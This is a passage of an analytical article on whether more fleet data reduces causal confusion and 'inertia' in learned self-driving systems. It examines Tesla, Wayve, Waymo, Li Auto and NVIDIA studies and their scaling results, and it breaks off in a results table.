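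The same test drive included a case where more data alone would have taught the wrong behaviour. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of drivers come to a complete halt at a stop sign. Regulators wanted a complete halt, and Musk said Tesla had trained the system to make one. A random sample of a million approaches to stop signs from the fleet would include about 5,000 full stops. A sample of ten million would include about 50,000, which is still one in 200, so a network that copies the usual behaviour would still roll through. Strictly speaking, the network would be copying a real human habit rather than relying on a spurious cue, but the arithmetic is the same as for move-off frames at a red light. The developers had to change the mix of examples to get the behaviour they wanted, and even so, the car rolled over the line at one junction during the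 drive.

At another junction it nearly ran a red light and Musk had to intervene. InsideEVs concluded that the system needed more training. That may well be right, but nobody can tell from the outside whether the network misread the light or responded to something else, such as traffic starting to move in the next lane. More clips would help with either error only if they included examples of the distinction the network had missed.

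### Two billion inputs and two outputs

Elluswamy gave a fuller technical account in October 2025, in a remote talk to a workshop at ICCV, a computer vision conference. *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) is a transcript of the talk. He also posted a written version on X, and wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) includes a translation of it. He addresses spurious correlations directly in these accounts.

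He starts from the size of the problem. A token is the unit in which a network takes in data, and he assumes one token for each patch of 5 by 5 pixels. With seven cameras, 36 frames a second, 5 million pixels a frame and 30 seconds of history, the video alone comes to

$$\frac{7 \times 36 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times 30}{25} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The input also includes the map and route for the next few miles, sound from microphones, and readings of the car's own motion, such as its speed, taken 100 times a second. Elluswamy rounds the total to 2 billion tokens. The network has to turn these into two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. He offered the 30 seconds as an illustration, so the cars on sale may well use less.

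Readings of the car's own motion make up almost none of that input. At 100 readings a second, thirty seconds of speed is 3,000 numbers, about two for every million video tokens. Yet these readings are the part most likely to cause copycat behaviour, because people rarely change what they are doing from one hundredth of a second to the next. Thirty seconds of history would also cover the whole red-light wait in the earlier example, so the network would have a complete record of the car standing still.

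Leaving out the speed readings would not solve this, because the video also shows the car's motion. Tesla's system needs some history anyway, to keep track of things like a cyclist who has disappeared behind a van.

"You don't want obviously spurious correlations from the two billion tokens," Elluswamy told the workshop. In the written version, he describes the task as learning the correct causal mapping from inputs to outputs, and says it is extremely hard to do this without picking up correlations that happen to fit. The problem he describes is causal confusion, though he does not single out the car's own motion or mention inertia.

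His answer to it is Tesla's fleet, which drives the equivalent of 500 years, or about 4.4 million hours, every day. That is more than the company could ever store, and he said a random sample would be mostly boring highway driving. At thirty seconds each, the 10 million clips that Shroff's project went through total about 83,000 hours, which the fleet now drives in under half an hour. Tesla therefore has no shortage of raw driving data, and the size of its training set depends on how much it chooses to keep and can train on.

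Elluswamy listed three ways to choose which recordings to keep. Engineers can write triggers that save a recording when a set condition occurs, run small networks that look for a particular kind of scene, and constantly compare the model's predictions with what happened, keeping the cases where they differ. He showed rare events that the triggers had caught while people were driving manually, and said such scenes would be hard to stage because the speeds and positions of all the cars would have to be right at once.

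Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most promising of these against copycat behaviour. Suppose a network that only repeats the last action runs in the background while a person waits at a red light. It predicts "stay" and is right until the light changes and the person pulls away. The training set needs more moments like this, but the network's error is brief, because once the car starts to move, it predicts more movement. At 36 frames a second, a perfect copycat is wrong for about a thirty-sixth of a second. A trigger that waits for a lasting disagreement will miss this, and a very sensitive one will go off whenever anyone in the fleet starts or stops. Elluswamy did not give the threshold, so there is no way to judge from his account how many of these moments Tesla catches.

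People rarely sit at a green light for ten seconds, so no trigger can find many examples of them driving off after doing so. FSD could supply such examples if it got stuck at a green light and the supervising driver pressed the accelerator, and Tesla has many cars in which that could happen.

### What Elluswamy's examples show

Several videos in the talk are relevant to inertia, although Elluswamy used them to make other points. In one, a car running FSD waits for a flock of chickens to cross and drives on by itself after the last one. In another, geese stay standing in the road, and the car reverses and goes round them. A network that stayed stopped just because it was already stopped would have done neither. The videos show that inertia doesn't always keep the system stopped, but because Tesla picked them, they don't show how often it does.

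In the most impressive example, a car ahead on a wet highway spins, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla brakes fairly hard, at about 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier. Elluswamy argued that the network must have understood that the car was out of control, because it would not have braked like that if it had taken the sideways movement for a lane change. The argument is reasonable, and the example also counts against pure copying, because nothing in the Tesla's own motion suggested braking at that moment. But it doesn't show which feature of the scene triggered the braking, such as the angle of the spinning car, the brake lights around it or spray from the road. Finding out would require changing those features one at a time.

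In Tesla's simulator, engineers can run a basic form of counterfactual test by taking a recorded scene and making one vehicle cut across the Tesla's path while everything else stays the same. Elluswamy showed video of this but gave no pass rates.

He also pointed out that engineers can ask the driving network for other outputs, such as the 3D shape of the surroundings, traffic lights, signs, road edges, and an explanation in words of why it did something. He said these help with debugging and give "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system". They show what information the network has extracted from the cameras, but not whether its steering and braking depend on that information. The network in de Haan and colleagues' thought experiment, which brakes when the dashboard light comes on, might still label the pedestrian correctly if asked to.

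His remarks on evaluation, which he called the hardest problem of all, support the sceptics more than anything else in the talk. He said that if a team only trains on drivers' recordings and scales up, "your open-loop performance might look amazing" and yet the car may not drive well. So the head of Tesla's AI programme accepts that a falling error on human recordings does not prove better driving. He said there were many reasons for this gap but declined to go into them. Copycat behaviour would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary covariate shift.

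Elluswamy argues that a fleet makes good data selection possible, and he illustrates the result with examples. Neither the talk nor the post includes a test of which cues the network uses or a comparison of networks trained on different amounts of data.

### From version 13 to version 15

Each later release was trained on more data than the last, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the extra data.

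Tesla released version 13 of FSD in late 2024 for cars with its newer HW4 computer, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025). Version 14 followed in October 2025, and Musk claimed it had ten times as many parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, as Teslarati reported. By version 14.1.3, Tesla had also moved navigation and routing into the network and added handling for emergency vehicles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2025.32.8.15 Release Notes* (2025). In April 2026, Musk promised that version 15 would use a model ten times larger again and be far safer than human drivers, safe enough to handle complex situations without supervision, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026). The first customers received version 15 on 21 November 2026, and it still requires a driver who is ready to take over.

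| Version | Reached customers | Changes that Tesla or Musk announced |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Early 2024 | One network for city streets, trained on millions of clips |
| 13 | Late 2024 | Release for cars with the newer HW4 computer |
| 14 | October 2025 | Ten times the parameters; navigation inside the network |
| 15 | November 2026 | New vision encoder, trained on millions of internet videos; larger model |

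When one version drives better than the last, a driver cannot tell whether the training clips, the model, the computer or the cameras' resolution caused the improvement. Outsiders also have little data for comparing versions. Fortune (2025) cited a lack of hard data as one reason to doubt Musk's timetable for the software.

Tesla's main claim for FSD version 15 is that it improves the critical intervention rate 25-fold. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that Tesla did not publish the starting rate or the test conditions. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports Electrek's estimate that the new version drives about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which would put the old one at about 2,000.

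Even if the 25-fold figure is right, the car could still get stuck from inertia as often as before. A car that sits at a green light seldom endangers anyone, and the supervising driver only has to press the accelerator. If "critical" means what it appears to mean, such an event would not count toward the rate.

Tesla credits this gain, its largest recent claim, to better perception from a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into an understanding of the road. It trained the encoder on internet videos to improve generalisation and use data more efficiently, according to the summary of the release notes in 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026). These videos did not come from Tesla's fleet, and most presumably have no record of what a driver did with the pedals, so they cannot teach the network to link a cue to an action, whether that link is causal or spurious.

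It could nonetheless reduce inertia. In the invented red-light example, cutting misreadings 25-fold, from 5% to 0.2%, raises the chance that the driver moves when the network reads the light as green from 6% to about 63%, so "go" becomes the most likely action. Tesla's 25-fold figure is for interventions, and there is no reason to expect misread lights to fall by the same factor, but the example shows how a company could reduce inertia without adding any driving data.

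Navigation is the part of version 15 that Tesla credits to fleet data. The system learns from the routes that other Teslas take, for now only near the start and end of a trip. The other improvements that Tesla lists are mostly about seeing and avoiding things: signs, small animals, chains, potholes and deep water. On a 25-minute drive that Nedelea describes, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt found the car more cautious around pedestrians, and it braked for one before he had noticed the person. None of this is evidence for or against causal confusion.

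### Wayve's case for variety

Wayve has pursued end-to-end learning since Alex Kendall founded it in 2017, when, by his account, most of the industry thought the idea unsafe or had never heard of it. Kendall is more doubtful than Musk that data volume alone will be enough. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that in a safety-critical system "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away".

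He does believe in scale in principle, and was sure that Wayve's present approach, scaled up without limit, would eventually produce a car able to drive anywhere without a human. But he added that with unlimited data the network would amount to a lookup table of past experience, which nobody could afford to build. He therefore cares most about efficiency, which depends on which examples the network sees, how the learning algorithm uses them, and how far world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop, can extend the real recordings.

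A perfect lookup table would contain the case of a car that has been standing at a green light for ten seconds, along with what a sensible driver did next, so it would not need a shortcut. This is close to Spencer and colleagues' view that cloning finds the right policy once the data covers every situation, and it has the same weakness. Each lookup depends on what the cameras recorded, so if they recorded the green light as red, even a complete table will return the wrong entry.

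Kendall emphasizes the variety of Wayve's data. The company gathers tens or hundreds of petabytes of recordings from dash cams, vehicle fleets, carmakers and robot operators, across several countries and with different combinations of cameras, radar and laser sensors. It uses unsupervised learning, which groups recordings by similarity without human labels, to find unusual events, and trains further on scenarios its system handles badly. Much of this resembles Tesla's process, but Tesla's clips come largely from its own cars, which have similar cameras.

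He cites how quickly the system adapts as evidence that variety works. A year before the interview, Wayve was driving only in central London, and since then it has driven on motorways and in continental Europe, Japan and North America. His best example is Tokyo, where both the country and the car were new to Wayve. It gave journalists rides in a Nissan there four months after first driving in the city and first getting access to the vehicle.

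It's a real achievement, and a system that had merely memorised London could not have done it, but it leaves a lot unmeasured. The four-month figure doesn't tell us how much local data was collected, and a company can record a great deal of Tokyo traffic in that time. Japan and Britain also both drive on the left, which removes one of the larger differences between them. A press drive gives no failure rate to compare with the amount of local data, and it doesn't show whether the car ever stayed stopped when it should have gone.

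Some of Kendall's other examples bear more directly on why the car acts as it does. At a junction where something blocked the view, the car edged forward until it could see, then turned. In London fog it slows down. He attributes both behaviors to training the network to predict what will happen next, and calls them emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them. But human drivers also edge forward at blind junctions and slow down in fog, so the network could have copied either habit directly from the recordings. And a car that edges forward may be responding to the blocked view, as Kendall believes, or to a junction layout where drivers usually edge forward. Testing the car at the same junction with the view cleared would show which.

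The variety in Wayve's data also carries a risk, because driving data from many partners could have the same structure as the pooled robot datasets that led models to learn shortcuts in Xing and colleagues' study. If all the footage from a high-mounted camera came from delivery vans in one country, a network could learn to drive like a van in that country whenever the camera sits high. Overlap here would mean having the same kinds of vehicle in several countries and several kinds of vehicle in each. Driving an unfamiliar car in an unfamiliar city is a fair test of whether the network has learned such a link, provided that someone scores its driving in the first days there, before training on local recordings can correct the problem.

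## Waymo's study of scale in motion planning

Tesla and Wayve argue for fleet data mainly from examples. Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, published measurements in June 2025. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 networks and fitted scaling laws, curves that relate a network's error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. The error fell steadily as computation grew, as did the number of failures when the networks drove in simulation.

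This appears to contradict Codevilla and colleagues, whose cars got stuck more often when trained on ten times the data. Whether it does depends largely on how the researchers set up the driving test.

### Tracked positions instead of camera images

The networks in this study are not end-to-end, because a separate perception system first turns the sensor data into a list of objects. Each network receives five seconds of tracked positions for the Waymo car and the road users around it, along with the road lines and the state of the traffic lights, and predicts the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users at once.

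The model produces the motion as a string of tokens, each standing for a small movement. Each example has 176 tokens, two per second for each road user. The design builds on *MotionLM* (2023), an earlier model that forecasts traffic the way a language model continues a text. *MotionLM* needs only 169 different tokens, a grid of 13 by 13, because each one codes a change from the road user's previous movement. Repeating that movement is always the same token, whatever the speed, so it is very easy for the network to express. At a red light, it is the right answer hundreds of times.

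Training minimises the logarithmic loss on the next token, the same loss that Foster and colleagues analysed in their case for behavioural cloning.

The recordings come from Waymo's safety drivers while they were driving by hand. From nearly 6 million runs, the researchers took 59.8 million segments of 30 seconds each, after some filtering to add variety and remove duplicates. They give the total as both 447,000 and 500,000 hours. Multiplying out the segments gives about 498,000 hours, so the higher figure may count some overlapping stretches twice, though Baniodeh and colleagues don't explain the difference. The recordings cover 5.6 million miles of city driving. Using the lower total, the average speed is 12 or 13 miles an hour, presumably because the cars spent a lot of time stopped at lights.

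Either total is more than 4,000 times what Codevilla and colleagues used. The dataset has about six times the ten million clips at which Musk said the results become incredible.

Each segment yields about nine training examples, for a total of 541 million. The examples are 16 seconds long and start 1.5 seconds apart, so each overlaps the next by about 90%.

### What the curves relate

The networks had between 0.9 and 118 million parameters. The researchers fixed seven budgets of computation, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. Within a budget, they could train a small network on many examples or a large one on few, so they tried a range of sizes, fitted a parabola to the resulting losses and took its lowest point as the best use of that budget. The best losses follow

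$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

Here $C$ is the computation, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Because $b$ is negative, the first term shrinks as $C$ grows, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much computation Waymo added. A curve that includes $L_\infty$ fitted the results significantly better than one without it.

The best network size $N$ and the best number of training examples $D$ grow at different rates:

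$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.63 \pm 0.08} \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.44 \pm 0.06}$$

The table works out what these exponents imply.

| Computation | Best network size | Best number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| × 10 | × 4.3 | × 2.8 |
| × 100 | × 18 | × 7.6 |
| × 190 | × 27 | × 10 |

The last row is the most relevant to a company with a fleet, which would need a network 27 times as large and nearly 200 times the computation to make the best use of ten times as many examples. This fits Elluswamy's account that Tesla's fleet records far more than the company could store.

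These networks still need more data than language models do. For the same amount of computation, the best network for predicting traffic is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trains on many more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving requires less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning. They also point out that most of the recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight.

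In these formulas, $D$ counts the examples a network processed in training, not the amount of driving Waymo collected. The researchers trained every network in the main study on the same collection of recordings and varied $D$ by changing the number of training steps. The curve therefore shows the effect of training larger networks for longer on existing recordings, but not the effect of doubling the fleet or recording in new places.

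Baniodeh and colleagues do write down a formula that would separate the effect of data from the effect of size:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{r}} + \frac{B}{D^{s}}$$

$E$ is again a floor, and the last term is the part of the loss that more examples can remove while the network stays the same size. But the Waymo researchers used the parabolas to find the best combinations and gave no values for $B$ or $s$. Network size, examples and computation all grow together along their main curve, so it can't show how much data alone would have improved the results. Codevilla and colleagues changed the hours of driving while keeping the network the same, and inertia grew in that comparison.

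### What the floor may contain

Some of the floor $L_\infty$ must come from human variety, since two good drivers will not always do the same thing in the same situation. Baniodeh and colleagues think other factors may also contribute, most likely the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between examples and the basic set of perception features, but they leave the question to later work.

Of these, the perception features are the most relevant to causal confusion. A list of tracked positions leaves out a pedestrian's glance or a driver's wave. If the safety driver responded to something like that, the network cannot recover the reason from any number of recordings in this format. Swamy and colleagues showed that a copied policy missing something the expert knew can start to treat its own past actions as evidence. So a loss curve that flattens might mean that a network has learned nearly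 everything there is to learn, or that it is relying on cues to fill a gap in its inputs.

The Waymo car's own motion was easier to predict than that of other vehicles. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of perception noise, because the car knows its own position precisely but sees other vehicles only through its sensors. A copycat policy would rely on the same precise record of the car's own motion.

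The researchers also trained networks on the tracked motion of other road users, without the Waymo car's own driving, and then tested them on predicting the Waymo car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles driven by a safety driver. A fleet's recordings therefore provide more useful training data, since each car also records the drivers around it. But all the observed drivers were near a Waymo car, often in the same traffic, and the researchers warn that this link may have inflated the result. The recordings also show less of what other drivers could see, so they miss more of the reasons for those drivers' actions.

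### How the networks drove in simulation

A network that predicts the motion of eight road users also needs a destination before it can drive. The researchers therefore trained each network briefly to output a plan for the Waymo car alone, with a rough route as an extra input. They used $10^{15}$ operations for every network, about a thousandth of the original training computation even for the smallest.

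Each simulated run lasts 30 seconds with ten decisions a second. Some of the surrounding road users replay what they did in the recording, and others are learned models that react to the car. For each decision, the network samples 128 possible paths, and the system picks one by the rule

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j} \mathrm{ADE}(y_i, y_j) - \alpha\Big(\mathrm{Progress}(y_i) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j}\mathrm{Progress}(y_j)\Big)$$

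$R$ is the number of paths, 128. $\mathrm{ADE}(y_i, y_j)$ is the average distance between two paths over their length, so the first part favours the path closest to all the others. $\mathrm{Progress}$ is how far a path gets along the route. The second part favours paths that get further than average, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does so. The car follows the chosen path for a tenth of a second, and then the network samples 128 new ones.

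An invented example shows how much can depend on $\alpha$. A car is standing at a light that has just turned green, and the network gives a 6% chance that the driver moves, as in the earlier red-light example. The car sets off in about 8 of the 128 paths and stays in the other 120. Suppose each departing path ends 30 metres up the road and is on average 10 metres from a staying path. If $\alpha$ is zero, the car stays, because a staying path is on average 0.6 metres from the others and a departing one 9.4 metres. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.29, the car sets off, even though the network's predictions are the same.

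Baniodeh and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each network. They counted the runs in which the car made much more progress than the human driver had and the runs in which it made much less, then adjusted $\alpha$ until the ratio of the two counts was similar for every network. They did this because some policies are more assertive than others, and they wanted to compare skill at the same level of assertiveness.

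A run counts as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human did. The number of failures $\eta$ fell as computation grew, along a curve of the same form as the loss, again with a floor, $K_\eta$.

Neither the description of this result nor the chart's caption gives the number of scenarios in the test, so readers can see the trend in failure counts but can't tell whether the best network failed in one run in five or one in five hundred. The researchers also appear to have tuned $\alpha$ on the same scenarios they used for scoring, though this probably made little difference because they tuned only one number per network.

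### What the test can detect about inertia

A car that never moves off from a green light would fail this test, because it would make much less progress than the human. In that respect, the test is better at detecting inertia than any open-loop measure, including the study's two distance measures. One scores only the path nearest to the human's out of 12 representative paths, so a network that gives a very high probability to staying put can still score well if one of its 12 paths sets off. The other is stricter because it weights each path by its probability, but it still doesn't test what happens once the car follows the network's choice.

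However, tuning $\alpha$ weakens the test. Suppose larger networks waited longer at green lights, which would increase the number of slow runs. The researchers would raise $\alpha$ for those networks until fast and slow runs were back in the usual ratio, and only then count failures. This would correct any general tendency to hang back before it could affect the failure counts.

The result is still real evidence for scale. A higher $\alpha$ also sends the car off when 8 of 128 paths wrongly set off at a red light, so a network that can't tell the two situations apart swaps one kind of failure for the other, much as oversampling the move-off frames did in the earlier example. For the total to fall at the same level of assertiveness, the networks must have become better at something, whether telling when to go, avoiding collisions or matching the human's pace. But the test can't show whether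 a larger network would still sit at the light if $\alpha$ were not raised.

Baniodeh and colleagues don't report the chosen values of $\alpha$. If the larger networks needed a stronger forward adjustment, that would suggest their own plans lagged more. A single $\alpha$ for all situations could also let opposite faults offset each other, for instance if a network was stuck at lights but too fast on open roads.

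They don't divide the failures by cause either. Too little progress could come from inertia, but also from excessive caution, a misjudged gap or a decision to let someone else go first. Because progress is measured against the human's, a run can fail even when the car drove sensibly and the human was in a hurry. Counting only the slow runs that began at a standstill with nothing in the way would have come close to measuring inertia directly.

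### Spurious cues in a list of positions

The inputs rule out some forms of causal confusion. These networks receive no camera images, so they can't be misled by the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' thought experiment or learn to brake at a familiar billboard. The perception system gives them the state of the traffic light, so most of the difficulty in the red-light example, where the model misreads 5% of frames, lies outside the network. Good results here are weak evidence about a camera-based system like Tesla's, which has to handle perception and planning together.

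Many misleading cues remain. One is the car's own history, because after five seconds at a standstill, the network's record of its own motion shows only a stationary car. Other road users can also mislead the network, and a study by researchers at Google and Waymo had already tested for this.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each recording in a set from Waymo and mark every road user that might have influenced the car. The team kept every road user marked by at least one person, on average 13% of those in a scene, and deleted the rest. They then had existing prediction models forecast the car's path again. A human driver would have driven the same way without the deleted road users, so the forecast should not have changed.

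The deletion changed the forecast error in a scene by an average of 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. The error rose in some scenes and fell in others, so the average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. In some scenes the forecasts broke the rules of the road map after the deletion. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models had been using other vehicles to work out where the road was, even though they were also given the map.

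The same team then trained on 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the training data. As the data grew, a model of a given design became more accurate and less sensitive to the deletions. This supports the companies' case, since more data of the same kind made the models rely less on irrelevant cues. Some reliance remained even with the full training set, which produced the 25% to 38% figures. The test was also open-loop, and it covered irrelevant road users, not the car's own motion.

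Ben Sapp and Scott Ettinger worked on both that study and the scaling study. The scaling study doesn't include the deletion test, which would suit its networks well because they too take lists of road users as input. The test would show whether the effect of more training continues at a much larger scale. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar levelling-off in much smaller cloned policies, and they say in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that better driving scores can't replace such a test.

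### From open-loop scores to simulation, and from simulation to the road

Before this study, most published evidence suggested that better open-loop scores don't reliably mean better driving. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, found that prediction models with up to 86% fewer parameters sometimes drove as well as the full-sized models, or better. *LaWanle* (2026) still calls the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores well documented.

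Baniodeh and colleagues reply that the earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, and that any of these differences could have weakened the relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results. They kept one simple design and one simple loss and changed only the scale. Open-loop and closed-loop scores then improved together, and the researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

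This is a fair point about the earlier comparisons, including the seven methods that Wang and colleagues ranked, but the claim is narrow. If a developer scales up one network and its prediction error falls, the developer can expect fewer failures of the kind this test counts. But two of the three ways to fail are departures from the human's progress, so the closed-loop score also partly measures imitation, and some agreement between the two is to be expected. The trend would also hold if all 84 networks shared a fault. Baniodeh and colleagues hypothesize that their simple design helped. That hypothesis fits poorly with studies at the carmaker Li Auto and the chipmaker NVIDIA, where driving in simulation stopped improving at some point as camera data grew.

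The Waymo researchers also caution that their budgets do not span enough orders of magnitude to establish that the driving results follow a power law. A parabola fitted the distance errors better than a power law did.

Waymo's blog post on the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, is much bolder. In it, Waymo presents the closed-loop result as the first sign that more data and computation in training can improve "real-world AV performance", and writes that developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger data and models will perform better. But the study included no driving on public roads, and the caption of the post's own chart describes the result as planning performance in closed-loop simulation. The simulated runs lasted half a minute and used a perception system's output as input, and some of the other road users were replayed from a recording.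 Waymo itself says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that replayed traffic is not enough for testing, because it doesn't react to what the car does.

Waymo's cars pair a scaled-up planner with an independent onboard layer that checks the planned path. In the same 2026 post, the company credits scaling laws for its progress but calls this layer non-negotiable. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), one of its vice presidents said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation.

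## Studies in which simulated driving stopped improving with more data

Two studies of end-to-end models, one from Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from NVIDIA, seem to contradict Waymo's result. In both, the predicted path kept getting closer to the human's as recordings were added, but simulated driving improved for a while before the gains slowed or stopped. Both teams enlarged the collection of recordings, which Waymo had kept fixed.

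### Li Auto's four million clips

For *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws* (2024), Zheng, Xia and colleagues collected about 4 million driving demonstrations in 14 cities. These are short clips, averaging 27 seconds each and totaling some 30,000 hours. The car carried seven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The network uses two seconds of history to predict several paths for the next six seconds, and the car follows the one with the highest confidence. The planning part of the network also receives the route, the state of the traffic lights and the car's own motion.

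They trained the network on 10,000, 50,000, 700,000, 2 million and 4 million clips. Every set had the same mix of 23 scenario types, and each run continued until the network converged. On 1,300 test recordings, the average distance between the predicted and the human path followed

$$Y = 0.6833 \, X^{-0.188}$$

where $X$ is the number of clips and $Y$ is the error on a normalised scale. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 12% and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 35%. Halving the error takes about 40 times as many clips. The curve fits the five points well (a correlation of −0.963), but it has no floor, so it promises gains for ever.

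For the closed-loop test, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. The other road users replayed their recorded movements. Nearly all the driving scores rose quickly up to about 2 million clips and more slowly after that. Only one training set, with 4 million clips, was larger than that, so the test can't show whether the scores would eventually have stopped rising. Zheng and colleagues caution that the closed-loop scenes did not match the open-loop ones, and they leave the cause of the difference to later work.

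The total score is a weighted sum:

$$0.25 \times \text{safety} + 0.15 \times \text{comfort} + 0.2 \times \text{rules} + 0.25 \times \text{efficiency} + 0.15 \times \text{navigation}$$

By these definitions, a car that stood still for the whole scene would cause no collision, break no traffic rule on their list and give a comfortable ride, so it would keep at least 60% of the full score. Inertia would therefore show up mainly in efficiency, which measures progress, and much of it could be missed in the total.

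The network's perception still improved on most measures as the collection grew from 50,000 to 2 million clips. Its score rose from 76.9 to 86.7 for finding stop lines and from 50.2 to 63.6 for crosswalks. Its score for locating movable objects rose from 57.9 to 62.3 at 700,000 clips, then fell to 58.3. The network receives the state of the traffic lights as an input, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether more data cures misread lights.

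On real roads, the model trained on all 4 million clips drove an average of 24.41 km between interventions, with a separate safety module choosing among its paths. Zheng and colleagues don't report this figure for models trained on fewer clips, so we can't tell whether improvement on real roads slowed in the same way.

### Adding the right clips

Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of adding clips of specific scenarios. They chose two types that the model handled badly, apparently a lane change near a side road and a merge from a side road onto a highway, and increased the number of clips of each while keeping the total at 2 million.

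| Scenario type | Clips of that type | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Side-road lane change | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Merge onto a highway | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Zheng and colleagues cut the error by a third in lane changes with roughly 17,000 extra clips, and by about a quarter in merges with roughly 1,900. If these scenarios followed the overall curve, indiscriminate collection would need about eight times the whole dataset to match the gain in lane changes and between four and five times to match the gain in merges. This is good evidence for Tesla's practice of adding clips of whatever its system does badly, though Zheng and colleagues measured the gains only open-loop.

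In a further test they removed two scenario types from training, steering round an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn at a junction. With 50,000 clips, the model did worse on these than on similar scenarios it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and for the highway scenario it had reversed. The model seems to have combined things it had learned separately, such as queuing at red lights and turning. This would have been harder for a network that had tied each manoeuvre to its usual surroundings, so the result is some evidence that more data helps, though this test was also only open-loop.

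### NVIDIA's plateau at 256 hours

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used ten training sets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and the test areas did not overlap with the training areas. In the main experiments, the network received one front-camera image, a command such as "turn left", and the car's current speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

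The network's inputs deliberately excluded the car's past positions, because past motion can predict future motion so well that the network may learn little from the road scene. This only partly guards against copycat behaviour, since the network still received the car's current speed, which Codevilla and colleagues blamed for inertia.

The open-loop error kept falling, but slowly. The predicted position three seconds ahead was off by 0.936 metres after 4,096 hours and by 0.912 metres after 8,192, so the last doubling gained less than 3%. A curve with a floor fitted best:

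$$y = \epsilon_\infty + \beta x^{c}$$

Here $x$ is hours of data, $c$ is about −0.4 and $\epsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. By this curve, reducing error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. The hours needed rise so steeply because the fitted $\epsilon_\infty$ is only about 7% below the error already reached.

For a fleet, 273,000 hours is not much. Waymo's study used more, and by Elluswamy's figures Tesla's cars together drive that much in about an hour and a half. But the estimate applies to one small network of 18.4 million parameters. A version with 31.5 million reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so some of the apparent floor was due to the network's size. The fitted curves also tended to underestimate how much data was needed. When Naumann and colleagues fitted one to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours,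 it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192.

The models then drove in NVIDIA's simulator, in two highway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance between failures, defined as leaving the drivable area, rose until the training set reached 256 hours (about 31,000 thirty-second clips), then stayed near 1 km. Neither making the training images look more like the simulator's nor enlarging the planning part of the network helped.

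The car leaves an almost empty highway every kilometre, even though about 92% of the data shows cars keeping to their lane. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift. This is plausible because good drivers rarely drift, so even 8,192 hours of data may contain few examples of returning to the middle of the lane. Copycat steering is a less likely cause because one image and three readings of forward motion contain little information about where the steering wheel was a moment ago.

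The test has almost no bearing on inertia because it had no traffic lights, and a car that simply stopped would never leave the road.

### Larger models and 70 million frames

Naumann and colleagues' result with the larger network raises the question of whether much bigger models avoid the levelling-off. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DriveVLA-W0* with vision-language-action models, which start from a large model trained on images and text and learn to output a driving path. Their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as Waymo's largest planner. They trained them on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames. The largest set came from over a million clips.

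They argue that a driver's path contains too little information to train such a large model, so models trained on paths alone soon stop improving. They therefore also train the model to predict camera images. The table shows the average error of the predicted path over three seconds, in metres.

| Model | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older driving network, 50 million parameters | 1.746 | 1.263 | −28% |
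| The same design, 7 billion | 2.139 | 1.224 | −43% |
| Vision-language-action model A | 1.542 | 1.483 | −4% |
| A, also predicting images | 1.599 | 1.056 | −34% |
| Vision-language-action model B | 1.420 | 1.105 | −22% |
| B, also predicting images | 1.344 | 1.064 | −21% |

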